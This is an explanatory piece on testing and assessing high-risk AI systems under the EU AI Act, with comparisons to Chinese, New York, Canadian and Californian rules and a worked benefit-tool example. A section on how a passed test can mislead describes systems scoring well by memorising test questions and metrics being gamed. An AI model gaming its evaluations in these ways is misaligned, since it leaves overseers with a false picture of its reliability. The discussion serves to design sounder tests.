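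This shows that "robust" can mean different things for similar products, but each system may have needed more tests than it got. The kidney cancer detector also had to cope with a change of source, since its developers trained it on one collection of slides and tested it on another from Aachen. Someone could also tamper with an X-ray. A standard for medical images should probably list both tampering and changes of source, and require a provider to give a written reason for leaving either out.

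The benefit tool's rate of wrongful refusals should stay stable when applicants send blurred photographs, a large employer redesigns its payslips, or a page is missing. Forged documents need a separate test because they should change the tool's answer. A testable clause might limit the rise in wrongful refusals to 0.2 percentage points when the provider replaces clean scans of 5,000 applications with phone photographs of the same documents.

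### From legal duties to a list of checks

A standard could also start from the law and work down to the checks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen et al., 2025) does this for all the high-risk duties. It groups the duties under 11 requirements, breaks these into 48 smaller ones, and matches them with 66 verification activities taken from standards, audit manuals and research papers. Each activity is labelled as a test of how the system behaves or as a control, such as a document, procedure or safeguard, and by whether it concerns the data, the model, the organisation's processes or the final product.

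Only 13 of the 66 activities are tests, and the other 53 are controls. Part of the imbalance comes from the Act, which contains many duties to document, log and manage. But an inspector working through the list would learn much more about how the company runs its projects than about how often its product fails.

The activities also have no pass levels. One of them is to verify that the provider applies fairness metrics across protected groups. A provider that calculated the metrics and found that its tool refused one group five times as often as others would have completed this activity. Buscemi and colleagues intended the list as a shared structure for others to extend with metrics for each sector, so they left this gap on purpose.

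They tried the list on a system that the Swedish truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. According to the entries, the engineers stress-tested early models under heavy simulated traffic and ran adversarial tests with synthetic attacks, including manipulated timing messages. An assessor could use these entries to ask for the right files. However, the entries don't specify what share of attacks the system must catch or how many false alarms a driver should have to tolerate, and some describe what the company ought to do rather than what it has done. The list is a good start on the test method but doesn't set the pass level or confidence.

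### General standards or sector standards

Those blanks lead to a dispute about what general and sector standards should each cover. A general standard applies to every high-risk system, and a sector standard applies to one field, such as medical imaging or hiring.

General standards are easier to maintain, give everyone the same vocabulary, and cover new products as soon as they appear, even in fields that have no committee. The Joint Research Centre wanted a small number of general requirements that were "sufficiently prescriptive and clear" for a provider to apply them to a specific use, with sector provisions only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one text can be both general and sufficiently prescriptive. They point out that in its original 2023 request, the Commission asked for specifications for particular uses where relevant and, failing that, at least a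 range of technical options with guidance on choosing between them.

In *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack*, the American law professor Christopher Yoo (2026) argues for sector-specific standards. He considers it unrealistic to expect one standard to govern self-driving cars, health care, hiring and criminal law, though a core of requirements might hold across several fields. He describes an automated driving standard from IEEE, the engineers' association, that concentrates on seven common driving scenarios rather than trying to cover the whole field.

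Dozens of sector standards would need experts who are hard to find, and the European committee is already late with its standards on ten general subjects. A small sector may also have only a few suppliers, whose engineers would then write the limits for their own products.

The EU's current plans include separate documents for computer vision and language processing, which divide the field by technique. A benefits tool that reads payslips uses both techniques, but neither document is likely to specify how many eligible families the tool may refuse.

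Tamponi and colleagues propose a layered system in which general standards define terms and the minimum evidence, standards for each field list the disturbances to test for, and the standards bodies keep an online repository of current test methods that providers can add to. The repository would be useful because test methods can go out of date within months. But its entries would be informative only, so following them would not give a provider the presumption of conformity.

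A general standard can fix three of the seven parts, the rules for drawing a random sample, keeping test cases secret and calculating confidence, because they are the same whether the test involves tumours or payslips. The metric, population, conditions and pass level depend on the use, so they belong in a sector standard. A public authority should set the pass level, for the reasons given earlier.

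### Two rules that contain numbers

China has written rules with a defined metric for chatbots and similar services, and New York City has done so for hiring software. The table compares both sets of rules with the seven parts.

| Part | China: generative AI services | New York City: hiring tools |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Answers free of 31 listed risks | Similar outcomes by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these |
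| Metric | Share of acceptable answers | Impact ratio |
| Population | The provider's own bank of at least 2,000 questions | Past applicants, or test data if there are too few |
| Conditions | Every language and type of content the service supports | Whatever conditions the data came from |
| Test method | At least 1,000 random questions judged by people, and at least 1,000 judged by software | Calculation by an independent auditor |
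| Pass level | 90% | None |
| Confidence | None | None |

#### China's question banks

The current Chinese figures come from the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), GB/T 45654-2025. It lists 31 risks, including incitement to overthrow the socialist system and breaches of privacy. The question bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 on each of the others. The provider must update the bank at least once a month.

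Two further banks, each of at least 500 questions, test refusals. The service must refuse at least 95% of a random sample of at least 300 questions that it should refuse. It may refuse at most 5% of another 300 that it should answer, including questions about Chinese history and politics. These requirements are well drafted because a service could not pass both tests by refusing everything.

A provider also may not train on a source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy". After filtering, reviewers check at least 4,000 random items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, and at least 98% of that must pass.

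The main figures were already in the 2024 forerunner, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, from the cybersecurity standards committee TC260. That document also required a separate result for each provision, with evidence for every "conforms". The company's legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality had to sign any in-house assessment, so an inspector would know whom to ask. The 2025 text has the 90% pass level in its main requirements but moves the sample sizes and refusal rates to an appendix of reference methods.

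Even with these numbers, the result depends heavily on the provider, which writes the questions. The standard sets how many questions there must be and what they must cover, but not how hard they must be. A provider that writes easy questions could pass even if a determined teenager could get around its service's safeguards.

The single pass level also lets a service pass while failing completely on some risks. If a risk has 50 questions in a bank of 2,000, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A service could fail all of the roughly 75 questions on three such risks, answer the rest correctly, and pass with about 92.5%. A minimum score for each risk would prevent this. It is also unclear how far companies will heed the rules while they rush to release new models, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University that translates the standards.

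#### New York's impact ratio

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) requires an independent bias audit before an employer may use software to screen candidates. The main measure is the *impact ratio*: the selection rate of one group divided by the selection rate of the group selected most often. If an employer interviews 30% of male applicants and 20% of female applicants, the ratio for women is:

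20% ÷ 30% = 0.67

Women are thus selected at two-thirds of the rate for men. Two auditors with the same data should get the same figure, which most AI rules don't make possible. US federal guidelines on hiring generally treat a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, and 0.67 is well below that. The city adopted the calculation but set no level at which a tool fails. In effect, the law only requires measuring and publishing the results. The city's consumer and worker protection department, DCWP, explains that the law doesn't require any specific action after a bad result, though the employer may still be breaking discrimination law.

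The city's worked example also shows how unstable the ratio is for small groups. It includes 17 Native American women, of whom the tool selected 7, for an impact ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90 and changed the result of the four-fifths test from fail to pass.

An auditor may exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data. In the example of about 2,570 applicants, the auditor could drop three groups of 17, 24 and 32 people. This avoids publishing meaningless ratios, but nobody then checks how the tool treats those applicants. Auditors may use test data when there is too little past data for a "statistically significant" audit, but according to LexBlog, a legal news site, the city has set no specific requirement for statistical significance.

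### How many tests are enough

A sample result is an estimate, so a standard that sets a pass level must also state the confidence required. In the Chinese test, a service that answers 88% of all such questions acceptably has about a 3% chance of scoring 90% or more on a random sample of 1,000. If the provider quietly ran the test 12 times with fresh samples, it would have about a 30% chance of passing at least once. To show with 95% confidence that its true rate is at least 90%, a service would need about 916 acceptable answers out of 1,000.

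Much stricter limits need much larger samples. Take the rate of 1 wrongful refusal in 10,000 decisions from the earlier worked example. If a tool fails at exactly that rate, the probability that it gets through *n* independent tests without a failure is 0.9999 multiplied by itself *n* times. For 95% confidence, that probability must be no more than 5%:

0.9999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

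If the tool never fails during the test, the number of cases needed is approximately 3 divided by the permitted failure rate. If it fails once, the provider needs more cases to support the same claim, because the probability of seeing at most one failure at the permitted rate must be no higher than 5%. For a permitted rate of 1 in 10,000, this takes about 47,400 tests.

A test that looks stricter is not always better. The table shows how often a very good tool, with a true rate of 1 in 100,000, would pass each version.

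| Failures allowed | Tests needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 | Chance that a tool with a rate of 1 in 100,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 30,000 | 74% |
| 1 | About 47,400 | 92% |
| 2 | About 63,000 | 97% |

If no failures are allowed, a tool ten times better than required would still fail the requirement about a quarter of the time. The provider can allow one failure by running more tests, but it should decide this before it starts. If it runs 30,000 tests and adds another 17,400 only when it sees one failure, a tool exactly at the limit passes almost 8% of the time instead of 5%.

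Running 30,000 applications through the tool is easy, but working out the correct decisions takes caseworkers' time. To count wrongful refusals, they only need to examine the applications the tool refuses. If it refuses one in six, that is about 5,000 cases. At half an hour each, the review takes 2,500 hours, or more than a year of work for one person. The budget for a national tool can cover this, but a small town's probably can't.

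#### Small groups

The same arithmetic limits what anyone can claim about a minority. If a test of 1,000 families with irregular wages finds no wrongful refusals, it shows only that the rate for such families is below about 0.3%. For a group of 100, the limit is about 3%. For 17 people, like the Native American women in New York's example, it is about 16%, so a tool that fails one in seven people in such a group could still make no errors in the test.

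A provider can collect extra cases from small groups, combine several years of applications, or pool data with other agencies that use the same tool. If there are still too few cases, an honest estimate will be a wide range. A standard should require the provider to publish that range and to check every refusal in the group by hand until it has enough cases.

### When testing cannot settle the matter

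Some harms are too rare to measure by testing before release. The earlier example tolerated one serious harm, such as an eviction, in 10 million decisions. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that a system meets this limit, the agency would need about 30 million decisions without an eviction. That would take three years of national use, during which applicants would bear the risk. Showing that an aircraft meets aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours would likewise take about three billion hours without one. Even a very accurate system will do harm when used nationally. Yoo notes that a model with 99.999% accuracy still errs once in 100,000 cases, which for the national benefit tool would be 100 errors a year.

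For such harms, part of the evidence has to come from the design. For example, the agency could enforce the earlier ban on refusals without a caseworker's approval by restricting the tool to approving claims or passing them to a caseworker. An inspector can confirm this restriction by checking the software and its access rights, without running test cases. Caseworkers may still refuse families wrongly, particularly if they give too much weight to the fact that the tool did not approve a claim, so their decisions need a separate test. Engineers can also sometimes prove mathematically that a component will never take a certain action. These proofs depend on restrictive assumptions, and they work better for a rule like "never pay more than the legal maximum" than for checking that the tool reads a crumpled payslip correctly.

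Some requirements can be tested only by monitoring a system after release. The IEEE driving standard separates 23 attributes that an assessor can verify by inspection from 6 that only real-world use can demonstrate. Other standards could copy this division so that providers know which claims they cannot yet make at release.

For the national benefit tool, suppose caseworkers recheck 14 randomly chosen refusals a day. After a year they will have checked about 5,100, and if none was wrong, this would show that wrongful refusals stay below about 1 in 10,000 decisions. The sample would also catch a sudden breakdown. The faulty update in the earlier example wrongly refused 4% of the day's applications, which would make about a fifth of that day's refusals wrong. A sample of 14 would probably include two or three wrongful refusals.

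Monitoring finds errors only after they have reached someone, so it is a poor substitute for any test the provider could have run beforehand.

### How a passed test can mislead

**Unrepresentative cases.** The figure of 30,000 assumes that the cases are independent and resemble real applications. Suppose the provider takes 300 real families and makes 100 versions of each by changing names and dates. If the tool treats all versions of a family alike, the test contains about as much information as 300 cases, and a perfect score shows a failure rate below 1%, not below 0.01%. Artificial cases enlarge the sample but, as Yoo explains, they don't add rare events the way new real data would. A family with three employers, a foreign pension and a recent bereavement, for example, may never appear.

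A test can use the wrong answers as well as the wrong cases. If the provider treats the agency's past decisions as correct, the test will mark a tool right when it repeats an old mistake. The requirement at the start of this section therefore has caseworkers decide each case afresh.

**Questions seen in training.** A system trained on the test questions can pass by remembering them. The safety measures in the 2025 Chinese standard include a bank of risky questions that the provider uses to improve the model and then to retest it. This is sensible engineering, but the clauses on the assessment's question banks don't require the provider to keep them separate from the bank used for improvement, so the final score may partly measure memory. Monthly updates help only if the new questions differ in substance from the old ones. The inspector could hold back a few hundred questions of its own and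 compare the scores. If a service scores 97% on the provider's questions and 81% on the inspector's, it has probably memorized some of the provider's questions.

A hiring tool can do well on a required test and still produce the disparity the test is meant to detect. New York's rule has a variant for tools that score candidates instead of selecting them. The auditor calculates what share of each group scores above the median and compares those shares. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and half of each group scores above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. But the employer interviews only the top 100, and 80 of those are men. The interview rates are 16% for men and 4% for women, a ratio of 0.25. The test doesn't detect this gap because the employer's cutoff is far above the median.

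The benefit tool's provider could meet its limit in a similar way by marking difficult claims as "pending" instead of refusing them. Wrongful refusals would fall to almost nothing while families waited for months. The requirement should count any eligible claim still undecided after, say, 30 days as a wrongful refusal.

**Changes after the test.** A test result applies only to the version that the provider tested. China requires a new in-house assessment after "important" updates, but the clause doesn't define "important". New York requires an audit no more than a year old, which works better for a tool that rarely changes than for one its vendor adjusts every week. For the benefit tool, a standard could require the provider to rerun the stored cases automatically after every change, and to test a fresh random sample if more than, for example, 1 decision in 1,000 changes. The stored cases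 aren't enough on their own because the developers will gradually tune the tool to them.

The world can also change while the software stays the same. The American property company Zillow used an algorithm to find and buy undervalued houses. It closed the programme after losing more than $1 billion when the pandemic changed the market in ways the algorithm's data did not cover. A reform of housing benefit could likewise make the benefit tool unreliable overnight. The certificate should therefore name the versions of both the software and the eligibility rules, and expire when either changes.

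## Assessing a system built for a set use

The benefit tool's provider has to work out what could go wrong, for whom and how badly before it can choose test cases. After testing, it has to decide whether to change the tool. Article 9 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to do this continuously, from design to withdrawal. Article 27 then requires the welfare agency to assess its own use of the tool, because the agency knows its applicants, staff and backlog of appeals better than the provider does.

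### The provider's assessment

Article 9 sets the main steps, and the draft standard prEN 18228 divides them into clauses. According to the contents list on iTeh Standards, a provider analyses and evaluates risks, tests the system, controls the risks, evaluates the remaining risks, and keeps collecting information after release.

#### Purpose and misuse

The provider first writes down what the tool is for, in enough detail for someone else to recognise a different use. "Supports benefit administration" is too vague because it would fit almost anything. If the stated purpose is "Decides new housing benefit claims from employed tenants, using payslips, bank statements and a tenancy agreement", an inspector can see that self-employed applicants fall outside it.

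The next thing to assess is foreseeable misuse. According to the draft's notes, misuse can be unintentional and can also come from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. For example, a caseworker with 200 files to clear might confirm the tool's refusals in bulk. Or the agency might install an email assistant that fills in missing fields on the form, and the benefit tool would treat the assistant's guesses as the applicant's own statements.

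#### From hazard to harm

The draft separates four things that people often lump together as "a risk". For applicants with irregular wages, they could be:

1. a *hazard*: the training data contain few payslips from seasonal workers;
2. a *risk scenario*: a hotel worker applies in September, and the tool multiplies her August pay by twelve;
3. a *hazardous situation*: the tool refuses her claim and the reviewing caseworker misses the error;
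4. a *harm*: she loses the benefit and falls behind with the rent.

Writing out the chain of events is more useful than just listing "bias" in a register, because the provider or the agency can then see each step where they could intervene. They could collect more payslips, use a full year's income, give the caseworker better information, or pay the family during an appeal.

To find hazards, a provider can follow a claim through every step and read past complaints and successful appeals. It should also talk to people who help applicants with the forms. Article 9 requires it to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. ETUC reports that the draft standard explicitly covers these groups' needs.

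#### Estimating the risk

The provider can estimate how often the harm occurs by multiplying along the chain. Suppose 1,000 of the agency's 10,000 eligible families have irregular wages. One in five applies after an unusually good month, the tool misjudges 30% of those, and caseworkers catch half of the errors:

1,000 × 20% × 30% × 50% = 30 wrongful refusals a year

Each percentage needs a source. The agency's records can give the share who apply after a good month, a test can give the tool's error rate, and a trial with real caseworkers can give the share of errors they catch. If nobody has run that trial, the provider should give a range. If caseworkers catch between a quarter and three quarters of the errors, there would be 15 to 45 wrongful refusals.

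Severity needs its own estimate. If 1 in 1,000 wrongful refusals leads to an eviction, as in the earlier example, this hazard would cause about one eviction every 33 years at this agency. If 300 similar agencies bought the tool, the hazard would cause about nine evictions a year across them. The provider therefore has to count the families served by all its customers.

The order of filtering also matters. Gasiola and colleagues show that filtering by severity first can identify different systems as high-risk than filtering by probability first. The same is true of hazards within one system. A provider that first rules out every hazard that is improbable at a single agency would drop the evictions before anyone had considered how serious they are.

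#### Evaluation and controls

The provider now compares the estimate with the acceptability criteria it set beforehand. Suppose the criteria allow wrongful refusals for less than 0.5% of eligible families in each group. The estimate for families with irregular wages is 3%, so the provider has to reduce the risk.

Article 9 requires the provider to first eliminate or reduce the risk through design, as far as technically feasible. The provider must then add protective measures for what it cannot eliminate, and finally inform the deployer and, where appropriate, train the deployer's staff.

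The provider changes the tool to use twelve months of tax records, which cuts its errors from 60 to 12 a year. It also stops the tool from refusing anyone with irregular wages and sends those claims to a caseworker who sees the full year's income. In a trial, caseworkers correct three quarters of the remaining errors, leaving about three wrongful refusals a year. The provider also explains the problem in the instructions but counts no reduction for this, because it has no evidence that the explanation prevents errors.

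Putting design changes before warnings is sensible because a design change still works when the office is short of staff, while a warning in a manual may not. Without a fixed order, many firms would start with warnings because they cost almost nothing.

Controls can create new hazards. Here, sending more claims to caseworkers makes some families wait three weeks longer. The provider should enter that delay in the register as a separate hazard, with its own risk estimate.

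#### A sample entry

The draft standard's main headings do not specify the layout of an entry. An entry for this hazard could look like this, with illustrative figures and dates.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | H-07: too few payslips from people with irregular wages in the training data |
| Risk scenario | The tool treats one good month as typical of the year |
| Hazardous situation | The tool refuses an eligible family and the caseworker misses the error |
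| Harm | Loss of benefit, usually for two months; rent arrears; in rare cases eviction |
| People exposed | About 1,000 eligible families a year at this agency |
| First estimate | 30 wrongful refusals a year, or 3% |
| Criterion, set on 3 March | Below 0.5%, with 95% confidence |
| Controls | Twelve months of tax records; no automatic refusals for this group; note in the instructions |
| Evidence | Trial on 4,000 past applications, with caseworkers: 12 wrongful refusals (0.3%, upper bound 0.49%) |
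| Residual risk | About three wrongful refusals a year; meets the criterion |
| New hazard | H-19: longer waits for claims that go to caseworkers |
| Approval | Names of the product manager and the director, 9 June |
| Reopen if | The model or the income rules change, or this group wins more than three appeals in three months |

Three wrongful refusals among only 1,000 families would also have given a measured rate of 0.3%, but the upper bound would have been nearly 0.8%, so the entry would have failed its own criterion.

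#### The file and the review after release

After evaluating each entry, the provider evaluates the overall residual risk. It keeps the results and the test plan in the *risk management file*, which the draft defines as the records and other documents that risk management produces. An inspector should be able to trace any hazard in the file to a control, the control to a test, and the test to a named person's decision. The provider must keep the technical documentation the Act requires, including the description of the risk management system, for ten years after it puts the AI system on the market.

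The work continues after release, and the draft has separate clauses on collecting information, reviewing it and acting on it. Suppose the agency reports that eleven delivery riders who are paid by the day have won appeals since the launch. The provider, whose trial included no such riders, then has to reopen entry H-07, test the tool on daily pay records, and decide whether the tool can keep handling these claims in the meantime.

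### The deployer's assessment of fundamental rights

The agency must complete a fundamental rights impact assessment before it first uses the tool. *Article 27*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies this duty to public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. It also applies to anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. A private employer that screens job applicants with a high-risk tool usually has no such duty, although the tool could keep someone from getting a job.

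Article 27 lists six subjects. The agency's answers could begin like this:

| Subject | Possible answer for the benefit tool |
|---|---|
| The process in which the agency will use the system | New housing benefit claims, between the document check and the decision letter |
| Period and frequency of use | Every working day from January 2028, about 48 claims a day |
| People and groups whom the use is likely to affect | Applicants and their children, especially seasonal workers and people who need help with the form |
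| Specific risks of harm to them | Wrongful refusals; three weeks' extra wait for irregular earners |
| Human oversight | A caseworker with 20 minutes for each refusal and the power to overrule the tool |
| Measures if harm occurs | Provisional payments within five days, a complaints officer, and a named manager who can stop the tool |

An agency could fill in all six rows without naming any rights. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (2025) concludes that the Act provides for assessing rights only indirectly. The third and fourth rows make the agency look for the people its use of the system could hurt. But to assess rights, it would also have to state which right each harm affects, such as the right to social assistance or to equal treatment, and whether the law permits that interference.

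#### The draft template

On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft questionnaire for this assessment. According to its *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, the AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, and the questions follow the six subjects above. A draft explanatory notice covers who must complete the assessment, when, and how the duty relates to the provider's. The public can comment until 15 January 2027, and the AI Office is recruiting deployers to try the template on their own systems.

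Deployers must use the final template once the duty begins on 2 December 2027. They send the completed form to the market surveillance authority but do not have to wait for its approval. The Commission also plans an online version, which should make the form easier to fill in but will probably also make it easier to complete without much thought.

Consumer and human rights groups had asked for more than a form. CECU's *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the IAACT* (2025) describes the duty as a self-assessment with few procedural requirements apart from submitting the template. The European network of national human rights institutions, ENNHRI (2025), wants assessors to have expertise in fundamental rights and to involve affected people throughout. The Act only encourages such involvement, so an agency that consulted nobody would still have met its duty. Timelex's *Unlocking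 Ethical AI* explains that public-sector deployers should ideally consult representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations.

Two other provisions give the agency a lot of discretion. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 27*, another copy of the law, states that a deployer may rely on earlier assessments "in similar cases", including one by the provider. This saves work when two towns with similar residents use the tool in the same way. But a seaside resort full of hotel workers could copy the assessment of a commuter town where nearly everyone earns a monthly salary. The deployer must also update its answers if it "considers" that something has changed, so nothing clearly requires an update from an agency that never checks. The template could fix both problems by requiring evidence of similarity and listing events that always reopen the assessment.

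#### Overlap with data protection

Many agencies will also need a data protection impact assessment under the EU's privacy law, the GDPR. The *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* from DPD en xarxa, a Catalan network of data protection officers, combines this with the fundamental rights assessment so that an organisation describes its project only once. About 40 of its 64 pages deal with data protection and five with fundamental rights. The page count exaggerates the imbalance, since an assessor reuses the rights tables for every right, but an agency in a hurry could easily give the rights section, which comes last, the least attention.

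The legal scholar Alessandro Mantelero raises this concern in a guidance note for researchers seeking EU funding. He argues that assessors who start from data protection tend to justify their decisions in data protection terms, which obscures the reasoning about other rights. For example, the benefit tool could handle every payslip lawfully and securely but still refuse families who qualify.

### Ways of rating a risk

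Article 27 does not specify how the agency should rate the harms it finds. Canada's federal government uses the most mechanical method, a questionnaire in which answers earn points and the points determine which duties apply.

#### Canada's score

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The guide lists the maximum score for each area but not the points for each answer, so the case below uses assumed area scores for a federal version of the benefit tool.

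| Area | Assumed score | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 12 | 22 |
| System | 8 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 8 | 8 |
| Impact | 33 | 52 |
| Data | 28 | 55 |
| Raw impact score | 98 | 169 |

The raw score is 98 ÷ 169, or 58%. Scores from 51% to 75% put a system at Level III, "high impact". The department then adds up its mitigation points, up to a maximum of 77. If it earns at least 80% of that maximum, it may deduct 15% from the raw score.

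If the department earns 61 mitigation points (79%), it gets no deduction and the tool stays at Level III. With 62 points (81%), a 15% deduction lowers the score from 98 to 83.3, or 49% of the maximum, and the tool drops to Level II. One mitigation point could therefore determine whether a caseworker decides each claim, because the directive that the questionnaire supports requires a person to make the final decision at Level III but allows a Level II system to decide without direct human involvement.

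The department must meet the duties attached to the project's level whether or not it thinks them necessary. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, every project at Levels II to IV needs a peer review. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers a tool that helps officers organise their work on claims. Under an older version of the questionnaire, the tool had a raw score of 30 and was rated Level I, with no requirement for peer review or notice.

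This makes the Canadian method very usable. Two officials who give the same answers get the same level, and an inspector can redo the sum. It is less certain that the level reflects the danger. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains that the Treasury Board set the points by judging how significant each question was relative to the others. Someone else could reasonably have weighted them differently.

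The published maximums reveal three weaknesses:

- A department that doesn't know an answer must choose the option with the lowest score. In the example, not knowing the answers to questions worth 14 points would bring the raw score down to 84, just under 50%, and move the tool to Level II without any mitigation.
- Consultation is worth at most 10 of the 77 mitigation points. A department could consult nobody, earn all the other 67 points (87%), and still get the full deduction.
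- A system with the maximum score for both impact and decision, but no points elsewhere, would reach only 60 of 169, or 36%. That is Level II, "moderate impact".

The last case is unlikely, because a system that does so much damage would normally score points in other areas too. The first case could happen in any office, and the Treasury Board could fix it by giving each unknown answer the highest score until the department learns the real one.

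#### A separate rating for each right

Mantelero (2026) takes the opposite approach in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, a guidance note that sets out a method for the ethics review of EU-funded research projects. The note "does not constitute official EU guidance", but it is meant to match the AI Act's duties, so agencies may well borrow from it.

The assessor rates the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the rating reflects the likelihood, reach and severity of a possible harm, and how hard it would be to undo. The method does not give a numerical score or average the ratings across rights.

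A simple calculation shows why averaging is dangerous. Suppose a company rates likelihood and severity from 1 to 4 and multiplies them, so that the worst possible score is 16. It rates six rights. The right to social assistance scores 16, because the tool often refuses people who depend on the money. Privacy, free expression, education, property and freedom of assembly score 1 each. The average is:

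(16 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 6 = 21 ÷ 6 = 3.5

A manager who sees an average of 3.5 out of 16 will probably conclude that the tool is fairly harmless. The company could also lower the average by rating more rights. The note's annex has examples for 35 articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. If the company rated all 35 and every right except social assistance scored 1, the average would fall to (16 + 34) ÷ 35, or about 1.4, although nothing had improved for any family. With separate ratings, the right to social assistance stays at "very high" however many low-scoring rights the company adds.

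Even with separate ratings, someone has to decide which level is acceptable for each right, and so whether the agency may use the tool. But the ratings let that person see what the families stand to lose.

An assessor can reach such a rating with the Catalan template by combining likelihood and severity. Likelihood combines probability with exposure, and severity combines the gravity of the harm with the effort needed to reverse it. Rijo (2026) reports in *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* that the Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, released free software in October 2026 for a method with four indicators per right.

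If 30 disabled applicants were almost certain to lose their benefit, a low exposure rating could lower the assessed likelihood of harm simply because the group is small. An assessor should rate such a group separately.

#### The faults of risk matrices

These methods still grade likelihood and severity on a risk matrix. *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights* (Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues, 2025) also combines a questionnaire with a matrix, and applies the combined method to a loan system. Matrices are popular because a group of lawyers, engineers and caseworkers can complete one in an afternoon.

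In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox found that a typical risk matrix could correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Most of the other pairs fell in the same cell or in cells whose order did not reliably match the size of the risks.

A matrix can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Suppose "rare" means a hazard affects less than 1% of families, "possible" means 1% to 10%, and "moderate" covers losses from €1,000 to €10,000. One hazard affects 0.9% of families and costs each of them €9,000, an average of €81 per family that applies. Another affects 1.1% and costs each of them €1,200, an average of about €13. The matrix rates both as moderate but the second as more likely, so the agency would deal first with the hazard that costs about one sixth as much.

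Cox showed that risk matrices can do worse than chance when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common. The harms from benefit decisions are much like this, with many short delays and very few evictions.

The way a designer numbers the grades can also change the ranking, as Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel showed for the oil industry in *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices* (2014). For example, likelihood and severity might each have four grades. One hazard has the highest grade for likelihood and the lowest for severity, while another has the second-lowest for likelihood and the second-highest for severity. If 4 is the worst grade, multiplying the grades gives 4 × 1 = 4 and 2 × 3 = 6, so the second hazard ranks as worse. If 1 is the worst grade, the hazards score 1 × 4 = 4 and 3 × 2 = 6, but a lower score is now worse, so the first hazard ranks as worse.

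A matrix can still be useful for a first discussion, particularly if nobody has data yet. If the provider has numbers, as in entry H-07, it should record them and compare them directly with the criterion. If it has only judgements, it should record the reasons for each grade so that others can dispute them.

### What the duty must fix about the record

An assessment can be checked only if the law specifies what the record must contain, who writes and signs it, whom they must consult, when it is due, what triggers an update, how long the organisation must keep it, and who may read it. A gap in any of these can make the rest less useful. For example, if a law specifies the contents in detail but sets no deadline, an agency can write a thorough assessment two years after the first families lost their benefit.

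California's privacy risk assessment regulations settle most of these questions. The state's privacy agency adopted them in 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. They apply to larger for-profit businesses, so the welfare agency would be exempt. A large property company would have to comply if it used similar software to accept or reject tenants without meaningful human review, because the regulations count housing decisions as "significant decisions".

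The property company may not describe its purpose in generic terms such as "to improve our services". It must record what personal information it uses, how it collects that information, how long it keeps it, roughly how many people are affected, and how the software reaches its output. It must then set out the benefits, the harm to people's privacy and the safeguards, and state whether it will go ahead.

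Staff whose work involves the data must take part, but consulting outsiders is optional. The record names the people who supplied information, except lawyers, and those who reviewed and approved it. The reviewers and approvers must include someone with the authority to help decide whether the company goes ahead. This helps an inspector a good deal, who can then question a named director rather than an unidentified "compliance team".

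The company must finish the assessment before it starts the practice, or by 31 December 2027 if the practice was already under way when the rules took effect. It must review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. It must keep each version for five years or for as long as the practice continues, whichever is longer.

The submission rule is weaker because the regulator can't tell from a submission whether the assessments were any good. A senior executive must certify, under penalty of perjury, that the company has done its assessments, and report how many there were and what types of activity they covered. The submission for 2026 and 2027 is due by 1 April 2028, and later ones are annual. The company must hand over the assessments themselves only if the privacy agency or the attorney general asks for them, and then has 30 days to do so.

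| | EU, Article 27 | Canada, federal | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | Six subjects | 106 scored questions | Listed items, no generic purposes |
| Author and signatory | The deployer; Article 27 names no signatory | The department; the form names the responsible senior official | Named contributors and approvers; an executive certifies |
| Consultation | Encouraged for public bodies | Legal and privacy offices; outside groups earn points | Staff involved in the processing; outsiders optional |
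| Deadline | Before first use | At the start of design and again before launch | Before the processing starts |
| Update | When the deployer considers that something has changed | On a schedule, and when functions or scope change | Every three years, and within 45 days of a material change |
| Retention | No period in Article 27 | No period in the directive's assessment clauses | Five years or the life of the practice, whichever is longer |
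| Publication | Public authorities enter a summary in an EU database | Full results, in English and French | None |
| Submission | Completed template to the market surveillance authority | Publication on a government website | Annual summary; full assessment on request |

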